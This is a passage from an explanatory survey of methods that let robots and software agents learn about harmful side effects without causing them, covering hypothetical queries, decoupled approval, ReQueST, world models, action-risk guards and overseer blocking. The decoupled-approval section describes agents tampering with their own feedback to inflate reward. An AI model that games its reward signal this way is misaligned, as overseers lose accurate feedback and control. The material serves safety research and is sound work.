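A robot is less likely to learn from random questions that it shouldn't break an heirloom. Suppose its model of a house contains 10,000 state-action pairs, four of which would break the heirloom, and no feature in the model distinguishes these four, so answers about other pairs don't help. If the robot asks about 500 pairs at random, the chance that it misses all four is about 0.95⁴, or 81 percent. With 7,000 questions, the largest budget in the 2022 study, the chance falls to under 1 percent, but no owner would answer that many questions about a house.

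Anand and Saisubramanian propose a way to choose better questions in the same 2024 paper that introduced severity labels for disapproved actions. Their robot first groups states with similar features. In a room with vases, the groups might be squares with no vase, squares with a vase on carpet, and squares with a vase on a hard floor. The robot asks at least one question in every group, then asks more in the groups where the answers differ most from its predictions. For example, if it expects all four moves from a square to be safe and the overseer rejects one, it will ask more about squares of that kind.

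The robot also chooses the format of each round of questions. For each format *f*, it calculates a score:

ψ(*f*) / (*V*(*f*) × *C*(*f*)) + √(log *t* / *n*(*f*))

Here ψ(*f*) is the probability that the person will answer in that format, and *C*(*f*) is the effort it takes them. *V*(*f*) is the gap between the feedback and the robot's predictions that remains after the robot has learned from that format. The current round is number *t*, and the person has given feedback in that format *n*(*f*) times. The formula shown here omits a small constant that prevents division by zero. The second part of the score gives a bonus to formats the robot has rarely used.

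Suppose the user has a 90 percent chance of answering a request for approval, which takes an effort of 1 and leaves a gap of 0.3. The first part of its score is 0.9 / (0.3 × 1) = 3. A request for corrections has a 50 percent chance of an answer and takes twice the effort, but leaves a gap of 0.05, so the first part of its score is 0.5 / (0.05 × 2) = 5. Without the bonus, the robot would ask for corrections.

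In simulation, this method did at least as well as the alternatives at every budget tested. The 2024 paper also shows why a fixed choice of format is a poor idea. Approval alone needed many questions but did considerably better when combined with corrections. The best order also varied, with demonstrations working better before corrections in a box-pushing game and after them in a room full of vases.

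The journal version, published in February 2026, adds a test with 30 people and a real robot arm. Anand and colleagues had the arm deliver a plush toy and a rigid box across a table with obstacles, some of them fragile. Each participant trained the arm in four ways. The average penalty for side effects was 3.83 with the full method, 5.00 with an earlier method that also chooses among formats, 10.50 when the robot always asked for demonstrations, and 11.55 when it chose its states at random. The difference of 1.17 between the first two is slightly smaller than the standard error of the full method's score, so the full method may not really be better than the earlier one. Its much larger advantage over random states is more convincing.

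Participants rated approval as the least work, at 2.11 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.62 for demonstrations. An owner willing to answer yes-or-no questions may well be unwilling to guide a robot's arm by hand.

Choosing questions well reduces the number the owner has to answer, but it can't make up for a feature the agent doesn't record. A robot that records the heirloom only as "a vase on carpet" groups it with the cheap vases. It could ask about several of those, learn that breaking each one is a mild harm, and conclude that breaking the heirloom would be too.

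### Decoupled approval

The agent can also ask its questions while it works, rather than before it starts the task. In decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy in each state. It carries out one, asks the overseer about the other, and learns only from the overseer's verdict.

The purpose was to stop agents from tampering with their feedback. Imagine a robot that can either do its work or press a button that adds 10 to the next score it receives. The overseer scores work at 1 and pressing the button at 0. At first, the robot chooses each action half the time. Under the standard arrangement, it gets a score for the action it has just carried out. It receives 1 for working and 0 + 10 = 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button.

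Under decoupled approval, the button affects questions about both actions equally. Whichever action the robot asks about, there is a 50 percent chance that it has just pressed the button, so the button adds an average of 5 to the score. Questions about work therefore score 6 on average, and questions about the button score 5. Work scores 1 point higher, as the overseer intended.

The general proof uses the same idea. The learning rule makes an action *k* more likely in proportion to its score. Let δ be the overseer's true score, *c* the amount added by tampering, and ∇log π(*k*) the direction in which the policy has to change to make *k* more likely. Because the agent draws *k* independently of the action it carries out, the average change is

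E[(δ + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*)].

The last factor is always zero because making every action more likely in proportion to how often the agent already chooses it leaves the policy unchanged. So on average, only the overseer's true score affects what the agent learns.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every verdict. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, where an action might raise the score only for questions about itself. They also tested the method in a 3D game in which the agent collects apples and can corrupt its feedback by moving certain blocks. A standard agent, trained on rewards, tampered in 78 percent of its runs. An agent trained on approval of its executed actions tampered in 18 percent, and the decoupled version in 6 percent. An agent whose feedback couldn't be corrupted tampered at the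 same rate as the decoupled one, so the remaining cases were probably accidents. However, a neural network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would judge actions that the agent hasn't taken.

### Why decoupling doesn't protect the heirloom

Decoupled approval lets an agent learn that breaking a vase is bad without breaking one, because it can draw that action to ask about while carrying out a different one. But the method doesn't prevent the agent from drawing the same action to carry out.

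Suppose the robot keeps returning to the same spot beside the vase. On each visit, it has probability *p* of drawing the action that breaks the vase and the same probability of asking about that action. If its policy stays the same in the meantime, the chance that it breaks the vase before getting a verdict is 1/(2 − *p*), which is just over 50 percent when *p* is 1 percent and 67 percent when *p* is 50 percent. A robot that always takes the same action, like the box-pushing robot on its shortest route, will certainly carry it out before hearing the answer.

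A robot that learns only from the actions it executes would break the vase sooner or later. For a one-time harm like this, decoupling about halves the risk at best. Even if the robot receives disapproval before it breaks the vase, it may still break it, because one disapproval usually makes an action less likely without ruling it out.

Uesato and colleagues compare their method, decoupled approval, with human-in-the-loop approval, in which the agent describes the action it intends to take and the overseer scores it before the agent carries it out. The action can't corrupt its own score because the score comes first. The agent also never carries out an unjudged action, though it may still carry out a disapproved one unless a low score blocks it. They consider this arrangement impractical because somebody has to respond at every step. Decoupled approval lets the overseer answer later, so the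 agent could damage the heirloom before the answer arrives.

Asking more questions before each action would help. If *p* is 10 percent and the robot waits for answers to 20 independently drawn questions each time, the chance that it breaks the vase before getting a verdict falls from 53 percent to about 1 percent. The protection comes from asking first and waiting for the answers, and decoupling alone doesn't make the robot do either.

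Where the robot is when it asks also matters. Uesato and colleagues' agent asks only about the state it is in, so the overseer spends effort only on situations that come up. But by then the robot is already next to the vase, so for irreversible harms it would be better to ask about states it hasn't reached yet.

### Learning from recordings

An agent can also learn from *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions) that others produced, such as the logs of other robots, human demonstrations or records of accidents. For example, a robot that can study a recording of another robot breaking a vase doesn't have to break one itself.

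However, a recording of an accident usually has one label for the whole run, and most of the run may have been harmless. If a robot makes forty moves and the last one breaks a vase, the label doesn't identify the move to avoid. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) deals with this by comparing groups of recordings. It starts with a small set of bad runs and a large set of unlabelled ones, some good and some bad. The program draws a group of *K* runs from each set. If a fraction α of the unlabelled runs are good, the chance that the unlabelled group contains at least one good run is 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ, which is 97 percent when α is 20 percent and *K* is 16.

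The unlabelled group should therefore be safer on average. The program estimates a penalty for every action in every state and adjusts these estimates until the bad group has the higher total. Over many comparisons, actions common in bad runs and rare elsewhere end up with high penalties. The agent then trains without needing to try any actions itself. It learns to imitate the unlabelled runs, giving less weight to those with a high estimated penalty.

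A second method by the same researchers, in *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), drops the assumption that every unlabelled run is either good or bad. Runs can have any degree of danger, such as a drive that is only a little too fast. The agent imitates the recorded behaviour as closely as it can while keeping its total estimated danger under a limit.

According to their inventors, both methods produced safer behaviour than earlier ones in simulated tests, by a factor of 3.7 for the 2025 method and nearly 2.8 for the 2026 method. The tests included simulated robots that had to stay under a speed limit. Speeding is convenient to study because a robot can do it often and still complete its task, so it provides far more examples than a rarer event such as breaking an heirloom.

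Both papers define a bad run as one that does well at the task while violating a safety limit. Running a red light fits this definition, but a crash that ends the journey fits it poorly, even though the 2025 paper suggests vehicle accidents as a source of recordings.

The larger limitation is that a recording spares the agent from causing a harm only if somebody else has already caused it. One household's accident can still prevent many others, because a harm that can happen only once in each house can happen in thousands of houses. A recording of the vacuum cleaner accident in South Korea, for example, could in principle have taught every other machine of that model to avoid a repeat. But no recording can show a particular heirloom vase breaking while it is still intact, so the robot has to recognise that a recording of another vase applies to it.

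Careful behaviour also leaves few bad examples to learn from. If people break a vase on one trip in 10,000, then 1,000 recorded trips have only about a 10 percent chance of including a breakage. People tend to be more careful when an activity is more dangerous, so recordings may be least informative about the harms that matter most. The agent also cannot assume that an action is dangerous because nobody in the recordings took it, since people may have had no reason to take it.

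### Judging an action in isolation

With hypothetical queries, the robot can ask about disasters that have never happened, so it avoids this shortage of bad examples. But the answers are useful only if they are reliable, and Saisubramanian and colleagues doubt that people can answer reliably about randomly chosen actions. A single action doesn't show what the robot is doing overall. If it asks whether it may move one square to the left, the overseer would want to know whether it is going round the rug or heading for the cabinet.

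Some harms also come from a series of actions that are each harmless on their own. Mopping a wooden floor once does no damage, but mopping it twenty times in a day may warp the boards. An owner asked about a single mopping will rightly approve it all twenty times. The 2022 method can't represent this kind of harm unless the total penalty is a sum of penalties for individual actions.

Uesato and colleagues also point out that the overseer has to predict what an action would have led to, which is harder than watching the robot push a box and seeing where it ends up. They suggest that approval is easier to give for larger actions, such as going to a certain place, than for individual motor commands. Most owners could answer the question "May I take the box to the door by way of the rug?" But a larger action leaves more room for something to go wrong along the way that the owner wasn't asked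 about.

In the robot-arm study, participants who gave approval watched the proposed action in a simulation instead of reading a description, so they didn't have to imagine the movement. But Anand and colleagues still assume that the answers are accurate. A mistaken approval can cause harm because the robot records a penalty of 0 for the action and may then carry it out without asking again.

### Effects that nobody has imagined

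The original problem was that designers can't list every side effect in advance. Hypothetical queries seem to have the same problem, because somebody has to think of each question.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because the robot can ask about an action without first imagining its effects. It can go through its available actions without knowing anything about rugs or dirt, and the owner can say which ones would have unwanted effects. Recognising a problem is also much easier than thinking of it unprompted. An owner who would never have listed "don't push boxes over the rug" will probably say no when the robot asks to do it.

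Asking works only if the question mentions the details that make the side effect unwanted. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the robot's description of its state, every kind of feedback became less effective. A robot that doesn't record surfaces can ask only whether it may push the box to the right from a certain square. An owner who can see the room may remember that the rug is there, but one who is answering from a list of coordinates has no reason to object.

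Sometimes the owner doesn't foresee the effect either. Suppose the robot asks whether it may polish the vases with the cleaner that dulls their glaze overnight. The owner has never used it and says yes. Both have done everything the method requires, but the robot still ruins the vases. The owner could have given the right answer only after seeing the damage the next morning.

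## Human judgment of simulated behaviour

A simulator that modelled the cleaner could have shown the owner dull vases before the robot polished any. If the overseer judges simulated behaviour, premise 2 is false, as it is with hypothetical queries, but the simulator now works out the consequences for the overseer. Any mistake in the simulator can therefore mislead the overseer too.

### ReQueST

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method based on this idea. The agent starts without knowing how its environment works or which states its user considers unsafe, and it must learn both before doing its task.

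First, a program learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour. The model gives the probability of starting in each state and the probability of each next state after an action. Multiplying these gives the relative probability of a whole trajectory τ:

*p*(τ) ∝ *p*(*s*₀) × *p*(*s*₁ | *s*₀, *a*₀) × *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *a*₁) × …

The program then uses this model to generate trajectories for the user to label. The user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a set of neural networks (four in the experiments) learns to predict these labels. The networks learn from the same labels but start from different random settings, so their predictions tend to agree where labels are plentiful and differ elsewhere. The program converts their average prediction into a reward. In one experiment, good steps were worth 1, neutral steps 0 and unsafe steps −10, so a step with a 50 percent chance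 of being good and a 20 percent chance of being unsafe had a predicted reward of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

In each round, the program searches for one trajectory that scores highest on each of four criteria:

| Criterion | Quantity to maximize | What the user gets to see |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | *J*ᵤ(τ) = average over the steps of τ of (1/*m*) Σᵢ KL(*p*ᵢ ‖ *p*) | Behaviour on which the networks disagree |
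| High reward | *J*₊(τ) = Σ *R̂*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) | Behaviour that the reward model may be overrating |
| Low reward | *J*₋(τ) = −*J*₊(τ) | Behaviour that the reward model rates as unsafe |
| Novelty | *J*ₙ(τ) = (1/*N*) Σ *d*(τ, τ′) | Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far |

In the first formula, *m* is the number of networks, *p*ᵢ is the prediction of network *i* and *p* is the average prediction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If two networks put the chance that a step is unsafe at 90 percent and the other two at 10 percent, the average is 50 percent and the score is about 0.37. If all four put it at 50 percent, the score is zero. The criterion therefore detects disagreement but misses cases where the networks are all equally unsure.

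In the next two rows, *R̂* is the predicted reward for a step from state *s* to state *s*′. In the last row, the sum runs over the *N* trajectories the user has already labelled. The distance *d* is minus the average of e^(−distance between states) over all pairs of states from the two trajectories. It is −1 if all the states in both trajectories are identical and approaches 0 as the states get farther apart.

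A search that maximized only these scores could produce nonsense, so the program maximizes *J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ), which also rewards trajectories that are likely under the model. The number λ sets how much realism counts. At λ = 0, the program can put the agent in places it couldn't have reached by any real action.

The rounds continue until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. The trajectories also help the user decide when to stop, because they show the behaviour for which the reward model currently predicts the highest and lowest rewards. The agent starts work only after the rounds end. It uses the environment model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, adds up the predicted rewards for each, takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total, and then plans again.

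### Why show the user terrible behaviour

Reddy and colleagues show the user trajectories that the agent already expects to be bad, because unsafe states are rare in ordinary data. A network trained on 990 neutral steps and 10 unsafe ones can be right 99 percent of the time by always predicting "neutral". Showing the user more disasters gives the network enough examples to learn what they have in common, and lets the user say when a supposed disaster is actually fine. Reddy and colleagues don't claim that these trajectories approximate the most valuable questions, and an agent that maximizes reward will avoid the behaviour anyway.

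The evidence for this is mixed. Reddy and colleagues removed one criterion at a time in a car-racing game where driving off the road counted as unsafe, and removing the low-reward criterion hurt performance most. In a simpler navigation task, removing the uncertainty criterion made a difference, but removing the low-reward criterion did not.

A reward model that has never received a label for a broken vase has no basis for rating breakage as bad, so a search for low reward won't find it. The uncertainty and novelty criteria have to produce the first simulated breakage. Once the user has labelled it, the search for low reward can generate many variations without breaking the real vase.

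The high-reward criterion catches the opposite mistake. In the navigation task, the early labels marked states in the lower left of the map as neutral and states a little further up and to the right as good. The reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction would be better still. The program then proposed trips to the far corner, and the user labelled them neutral before any agent could act on the mistake.

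### The trap nobody visited

That navigation task was also the main safety test. The agent moves around a square with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. During training it starts in the lower left corner and can reach the goal without going near the trap. In the final test it starts in the upper right corner, with the trap between it and the goal.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two agents that could ask only about places they had been during training. One pursued the highest predicted reward and the other moved at random. Both could learn about the trap only by entering it, which they rarely did. Their reward models recognized none of the unsafe states, and the agents got caught in the trap 75 percent of the time in the final test. ReQueST's reward model recognized all the unsafe states, although no agent had visited one during training,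 and its agent never entered the trap.

An agent could avoid the trap and still fail to finish the task. A chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), a summary of the work for general readers, shows that the ReQueST agent reached the goal in roughly 60 to 80 percent of attempts, while the other two agents never reached it.

This clearly shows that an agent can learn about a danger without meeting it, but the conditions were very favourable. The researchers wrote the environment model by hand, so it was correct from the start. Each question covered a single jump from the starting point to any position on the map, with λ at 0, so the program could put the agent straight into the trap. The user was a program that always gave the right label. Under these conditions, even questions about random positions worked, only more slowly. The advantage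 came mostly from asking about places the agent hadn't been. When the final test used the same starting corner as the training, ReQueST did no better than agents that learned from real experience, and sometimes did worse.

The car-racing game was harder because the program had to learn its environment model from images. Freely invented trajectories looked incomprehensible, so Reddy and colleagues started each one from a real recorded frame and kept every later step consistent with the model. ReQueST still reached a top score near 1,700, compared with less than 1,000 for the agents that learned from real driving. But the recordings came from random driving, which may well have included trips off the road.

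### Apples and a cliff edge

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues replaced the simulated user with real people and the flat map with a 3D arena seen from the agent's point of view. The agent has to eat three apples, one of which is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In the main version, the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe.

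Twenty contractors first spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere and do as many different things as possible without falling off. They produced about 15,000 recordings, from which a neural network learned to predict what the agent would see next. This network served as the simulator.

One contractor then spent ten hours judging simulated clips by *reward sketching*. While a clip plays, the person uses the mouse to draw a curve whose height at each moment shows how well the agent is doing. The curve rises as the agent approaches an apple and must drop straight to the minimum when the agent gets too close to the edge. The first 500 sketches covered random behaviour. Another 200 covered clips the program chose because the reward model predicted very high or very low reward.

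The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learned by trial and error from the true rewards, ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were mistakes by contractors collecting the recordings. The standard agent's penalty for a fall was 1. When Rahtz and colleagues raised it to 5 or 10, the agent failed to learn the task.

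These results are the best evidence that the approach can work with real people. The person judging needed only ten hours, but building the simulator took sixteen times as long, even though it modelled only a small arena with three apples. Simulating a house would presumably take far longer.

Ideally, Rahtz and colleagues would have checked the finished agent in their simulator before letting it act, but they say the simulator was neither coherent enough over a whole episode nor close enough to the real arena. They instead chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the arena itself, which weakens the safety claim. They acknowledge that such testing wouldn't be possible in the real world, where a bad setting could break something.

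### A rug that never gets dirty

Suppose the box-pushing robot can show its owner both the direct route and the detour in a simulator before it moves.

In a simulator that models dirt, the box leaves a dark streak as it crosses the rug. The owner disapproves, and the robot records the same penalties as it would after a real trip. From its first real trip, the robot goes round the rug, so the real rug stays clean.

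Suppose the simulator predicts the position of the box perfectly but doesn't model dirt. The owner watches the box slide across a spotless rug and arrive two moves sooner. They approve, the robot records a penalty of 0, and on its first real trip it dirties the rug. For a robot that is cautious about unjudged actions, this is worse than no feedback, because the approval removes its reason for caution.

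The owner can't disapprove of an effect that the simulation leaves out. They may still guess that it would happen, since anybody who has pushed a box over a rug knows what that does to the rug, but then they are relying on their own experience and the simulation hasn't helped. If the simulation looks convincing, they may even dismiss their doubts.

Asking more questions wouldn't help, because all four of ReQueST's criteria for choosing them rely on the simulator's version of the world. The networks learn from the same mistaken approvals and may agree completely, in which case the uncertainty criterion can't detect the mistake. Their disagreement also measures uncertainty about what the user wants, whereas the problem here is uncertainty about what the box will do to the rug. The novelty criterion compares states, and if those states don't record dirt, it can't distinguish a clean rug from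 a filthy one. A high λ makes matters worse by favouring trajectories to which the model assigns high probability.

Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, found much the same gap in household simulators. Many record only properties such as an object's location and whether it is open or closed. If a robot slices raw chicken on a board and then uses the unwashed board for salad, such a simulator counts both tasks as successful. Lu and colleagues built a kitchen simulator with 77 actions and 262 objects in which raw meat contaminates whatever it touches, and contaminated surfaces contaminate whatever touches them.

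This works for contamination because somebody thought to simulate it. Designers who write a simulator by hand have to list the effects that matter, and they couldn't complete that list when they tried to write the penalties. Learning the simulator from recordings avoids the need for a list, but the recordings have to contain those effects.

An effect can also be missing from a simulation that ends too soon. Rahtz and colleagues' contractor judged clips of 50 steps, which is less than a second of the agent's time. A clip that short can show an agent approaching an edge, but not a cleaner dulling a glaze overnight.

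### Where the simulator gets its experience

ReQueST moves the danger from the agent's training to the collection of data, and doesn't necessarily remove it. Reddy and colleagues accept that random exploration may cause harm while the program is learning its environment model. They argue that one model can serve any number of later tasks, so the harm per task becomes small. That is reasonable for scuffed walls, but not if the exploring robot breaks the heirloom vase, because the owner can't get it back however many tasks the model serves.

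Safe recordings avoid this, but a simulator trained only on them may not be able to simulate a vase falling. To test a version of this problem, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording in which a contractor had fallen off the edge, trained a new simulator on the rest, and had contractors sketch a new set of rewards. The resulting agent was about as safe as before.

This worked because the danger had a visible boundary. The contractors had to give the minimum score as soon as the agent came close to the edge, so nobody needed to see a fall. An heirloom on a shelf could be protected in the same way if its owner disapproved whenever the robot's arm came within half a metre. Rahtz and colleagues give a counterexample, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the robot only has to open its gripper to cause the damage. They suggest training the simulator on plastic cups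 and hoping that it generalizes, but plastic cups bounce, and a simulator that generalized too far would show the porcelain cup bouncing too.

Learned simulators also generate details that have no basis in their input. In a second version of the arena, the agent had to avoid touching two red blocks. If the blocks weren't in view at the start, the simulator put them in arbitrary places. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of several fields, lists related failures.

 

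Small errors at each step add up over a long prediction. If a simulator gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a 50-step prediction is entirely correct about 61 percent of the time. An agent can also make an irreversible mistake by confusing two situations that look alike.

Planning makes these errors more dangerous, because a planner looks for the best predicted outcome, and a prediction may be the best only because it is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes this as a general hazard of learned simulators. Rahtz and colleagues' agent, for example, compared 128 sequences of actions each time it planned. If each sequence had an independent 1 percent chance of looking much better than it was, there would be a 72 percent chance of at least one such error, and the agent would be likely to pick it.

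### Judging a harm on a screen

Even a perfect simulation helps only if people judge a simulated harm as they would a real one. There is little direct evidence that they do. Reddy and colleagues used simulated users. Rahtz and colleagues used real people, but their "real" environment was also a video game, so nobody in either study had anything to lose.

Picture quality clearly affected the judgments. The simulated arena sometimes became a jumble of colours, and apples flickered in and out of view. Contractors had instructions to give a score of 0 when a clip was too blurry to follow. This is sensible when the clip may only show an apple, but a disaster too blurry to make out would get the same neutral score as an uneventful walk.

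People's standards may also shift with what they have been watching. In the virtual dog experiment, trainers rated the same mediocre step much higher if the dog had behaved badly before. A user who has just watched twenty simulated crashes, chosen because they were terrible, might find a scuffed wall acceptable. Nobody seems to have tested this with ReQueST. Rahtz and colleagues' rule that the edge was "all or nothing" probably reduced this effect, since it kept the contractors from grading one near-fall against another.

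Some outcomes are hard to judge even when a simulator shows them clearly. Reddy and colleagues mention that a user may be unable to tell whether an agent is doing well at managing a public transit system or choosing a long series of drug treatments.

### Predicting what software will do

By 2024, researchers had begun to apply the same idea to software agents, which use a language model to operate websites, office programs and command lines. These agents can delete files and send messages, so it helps to predict an action's effects before taking it. A *world model* is a learned model that makes such predictions, often as text when the environment is software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, covers seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web pages and Android phones. It generates what the agent would see next, given the history so far and a proposed action.

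*Computer-Using World Model* (2026) describes in words what an edit or deletion in Word, Excel or PowerPoint would change, then draws the resulting screen, without touching the user's document. In principle, an owner could look at that screen and object.

In most of the newer safety systems, however, another model judges the predicted outcome. *DreamGuard* (2026) predicts the next state in a compressed form that no person could read, gives it a risk score and can block the action before it runs. *SafePred* (2026) uses written safety policies to predict short-term and long-term risks. Its example of a long-term risk is cleaning up old logs, which looks harmless until somebody needs them for an audit. These systems can check every action without tiring a human reviewer, but they don't get the owner's reaction to a predicted outcome, which could show that this owner wants to keep the logs.

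An agent that has a world model won't necessarily use it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents the option of simulating their actions before committing to them, but the agents failed to use it effectively for foresight.

### How accurate the predictions are

World models have become good at predicting the next step in small, orderly environments. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that models trained on recorded steps reached 99 percent accuracy in a text-based world of household tasks and 98 percent in one of science experiments. On a simulated shopping site, the accuracy of models given only a few examples levelled off in the mid-50s. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, also finds that world models predict single steps on a computer fairly reliably, but whole procedures much less reliably.

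Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts irreversible effects, because these are rare. If one action in 200 has an irreversible effect, a model can be right about irreversibility 99.5 percent of the time by never predicting it. *Recall*, the share of the harmful actions that the model catches, is a more useful measure.

The closest measurement comes from *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which collected 4,939 actions on 193 real websites and sorted them into three levels of risk. The highest level covers actions with significant or irreversible consequences, such as deleting an account or sending an email. Models had to predict the level before the action ran. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified between 26 and 59 percent of the high-risk actions, depending on the test. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, identified up to 80 percent, but in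 that test it identified only 22 percent of the low-risk actions, so it probably raised many false alarms.

Training on the collected examples helped a great deal. The best trained model caught 90 percent of high-risk actions on new websites of a familiar kind, but only 67 percent on kinds of website absent from its training. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95 percent too low, since one risky action in twenty would still get through. Their models are now old, and *OSGuard* (2026) reports better results on a different test. Its most balanced model scored 0.76 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Neither test measures irreversible effects separately, so the accuracy for those remains unclear.

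The people who labelled the websites were trained and could see the real pages, but they too had trouble judging how risky some actions were. Zheng and colleagues let them carry out an action when they couldn't otherwise tell its risk, and revise a label after seeing what the action did.

Lu and colleagues' kitchen experiment measures irreversible harm more directly, although it tests planning rather than prediction itself. Six language models wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks. Depending on the model, 20 to 45 percent of the plans contained at least one irreversible failure, such as serving contaminated salad. The researchers then told the models to predict each action's effects, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary before committing to it. Irreversible failures fell from 1.03 to 0.26 per plan for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.55 to 0.30 for GPT-5.4. Weaker models improved less,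 and for two of the six models the share of plans with an irreversible failure rose slightly.

When Lu and colleagues tested the parts of this instruction separately on GPT-5.4, predicting the changes without checking for hazards barely reduced irreversible failures, from 0.55 to 0.48 per plan. Checking for hazards alone reduced them to 0.32. A model can track the positions of the chicken, knife and board but omit the bacteria because nothing has prompted it to include them.

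Simulations of software can also leave out side effects. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a real computer system is often too large to fit into a language model's prompt. Somebody therefore has to select what to include. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder containing a file that a payroll program on another machine reads every month. If the prompt lists only the folder's contents, the world model will predict the loss of the files but not the effect on the payroll program.

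### Running the action in a copy

In software, unlike in a house, it is possible to copy the environment and try the action there. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, which runs a proposed command in an isolated copy of the system and reports what changed. The approver, again a language model, then judges observed effects instead of predicted ones, and CAPER restores the copy if the approver objects. The report will show a change to a file even if nobody anticipated it.

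The copy does not include outside systems, however. If the command sends a message or writes to a remote service, the effect is real and occurs before the approver has seen anything. CAPER therefore has to intercept such requests and answer them with placeholders. The approver can see that an email would have gone out, but again has to predict what its recipient would have done with it.

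## Human approval of each proposed action

CAPER's approver gives a verdict before the command runs on the real system. An overseer can do this without a copy or a simulator by judging each action when the agent proposes it and allowing only acceptable ones. This takes the overseer's time, so researchers have tried having a program take over after a person has done the job for a while. Software companies now do something similar with their agents' permission prompts.

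### Blocking an action and penalising it anyway

*Trial without Error*, the 2017 paper by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, puts the overseer between the agent and its environment. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the state *s* and proposes an action *a*.
2. If the action is acceptable, the overseer lets it pass and the agent receives its usual reward.
3. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward.
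4. A program records *s*, *a* and the overseer's decision.

Suppose the robot is about to push its box through the spot where the heirloom vase stands. The overseer replaces the push with "stop", so the vase is unharmed. The learning algorithm still receives a large penalty for the push, as it would have if the vase had broken and the owner had complained. The robot becomes less likely to propose that push again.

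The recorded decisions provide training data for a classifier that predicts which proposals the overseer would block. Once the classifier does well on decisions outside its training data, it takes over the blocking and the overseer stops watching. Because blocking a harmless action does much less damage than allowing a catastrophe, Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a threshold so low that the classifier blocks many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent can learn its task.

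They built on *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, in which a blocked action has no effect. In their example, a robot on a grid tries to step into a lava pit. The overseer blocks the move, and the agent observes that it is still on the same square and got a reward of −200 or worse. It can't tell whether a person or the environment produced this result. The method doesn't depend on how the agent works, so an overseer can use it with any learning algorithm.

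Abel and colleagues tried this in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong in which they made it catastrophic for the paddle to exceed a speed limit. A program did the blocking because a person would have slowed training too much. An agent without blocking eventually learned to respect the limit and performed almost as well as the blocked one. But its total reward over 400,000 training actions was about five times worse, because it had to break the limit to learn about it.

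### Three Atari games

Losing a life in an Atari game harms nobody, so Saunders and colleagues chose one event in each of three games to treat as a catastrophe. Two of them oversaw the first 4.5 hours of training, watching every frame with the game slowed down so that they could react. The classifier then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

| Game | Event treated as a catastrophe | What the classifier did with a bad proposal | Result |
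|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | Moved the paddle up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Made the same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Made the agent choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

Agents with oversight caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and learned to play both games well, whereas agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game. In Pong, the same classifier also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

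In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, which would be excellent for a harm like a scuffed wall but not enough to protect an heirloom. If deaths are independent, an agent with a 0.0001 chance of dying in each frame has a 63 percent chance of dying at least once in 10,000 frames.

The classifier was unreliable in situations unlike its training data. Mistakes in the overseers' labels also made it much worse. With an earlier version of the classifier, the Road Runner agent died 0.002 times per frame. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the classifier, and the rate fell to 0.0001. When an overseer mistakenly approves a bad action, the action goes ahead and the classifier also learns to allow it.

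### A penalty without the block

To test whether blocking was necessary, Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that received the penalty but could carry out the action. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than all the reward an agent could get in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never increase its total reward. In Space Invaders, the algorithm limited every reward and penalty to 1, which made the comparison weaker. The comparison agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but never stopped causing them.

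There were two plausible explanations. The Pong agent chose its actions partly at random, so it might sometimes have picked a bad one by chance. Or further training might have made it forget the penalty, as happened to the agents that Lipton and colleagues studied. To separate the two, the researchers counted how often the agent proposed a catastrophic action while the classifier was there to block it:

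| Attempted catastrophes per episode of Pong | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes the action it rates highest | 0.079 | 0 |

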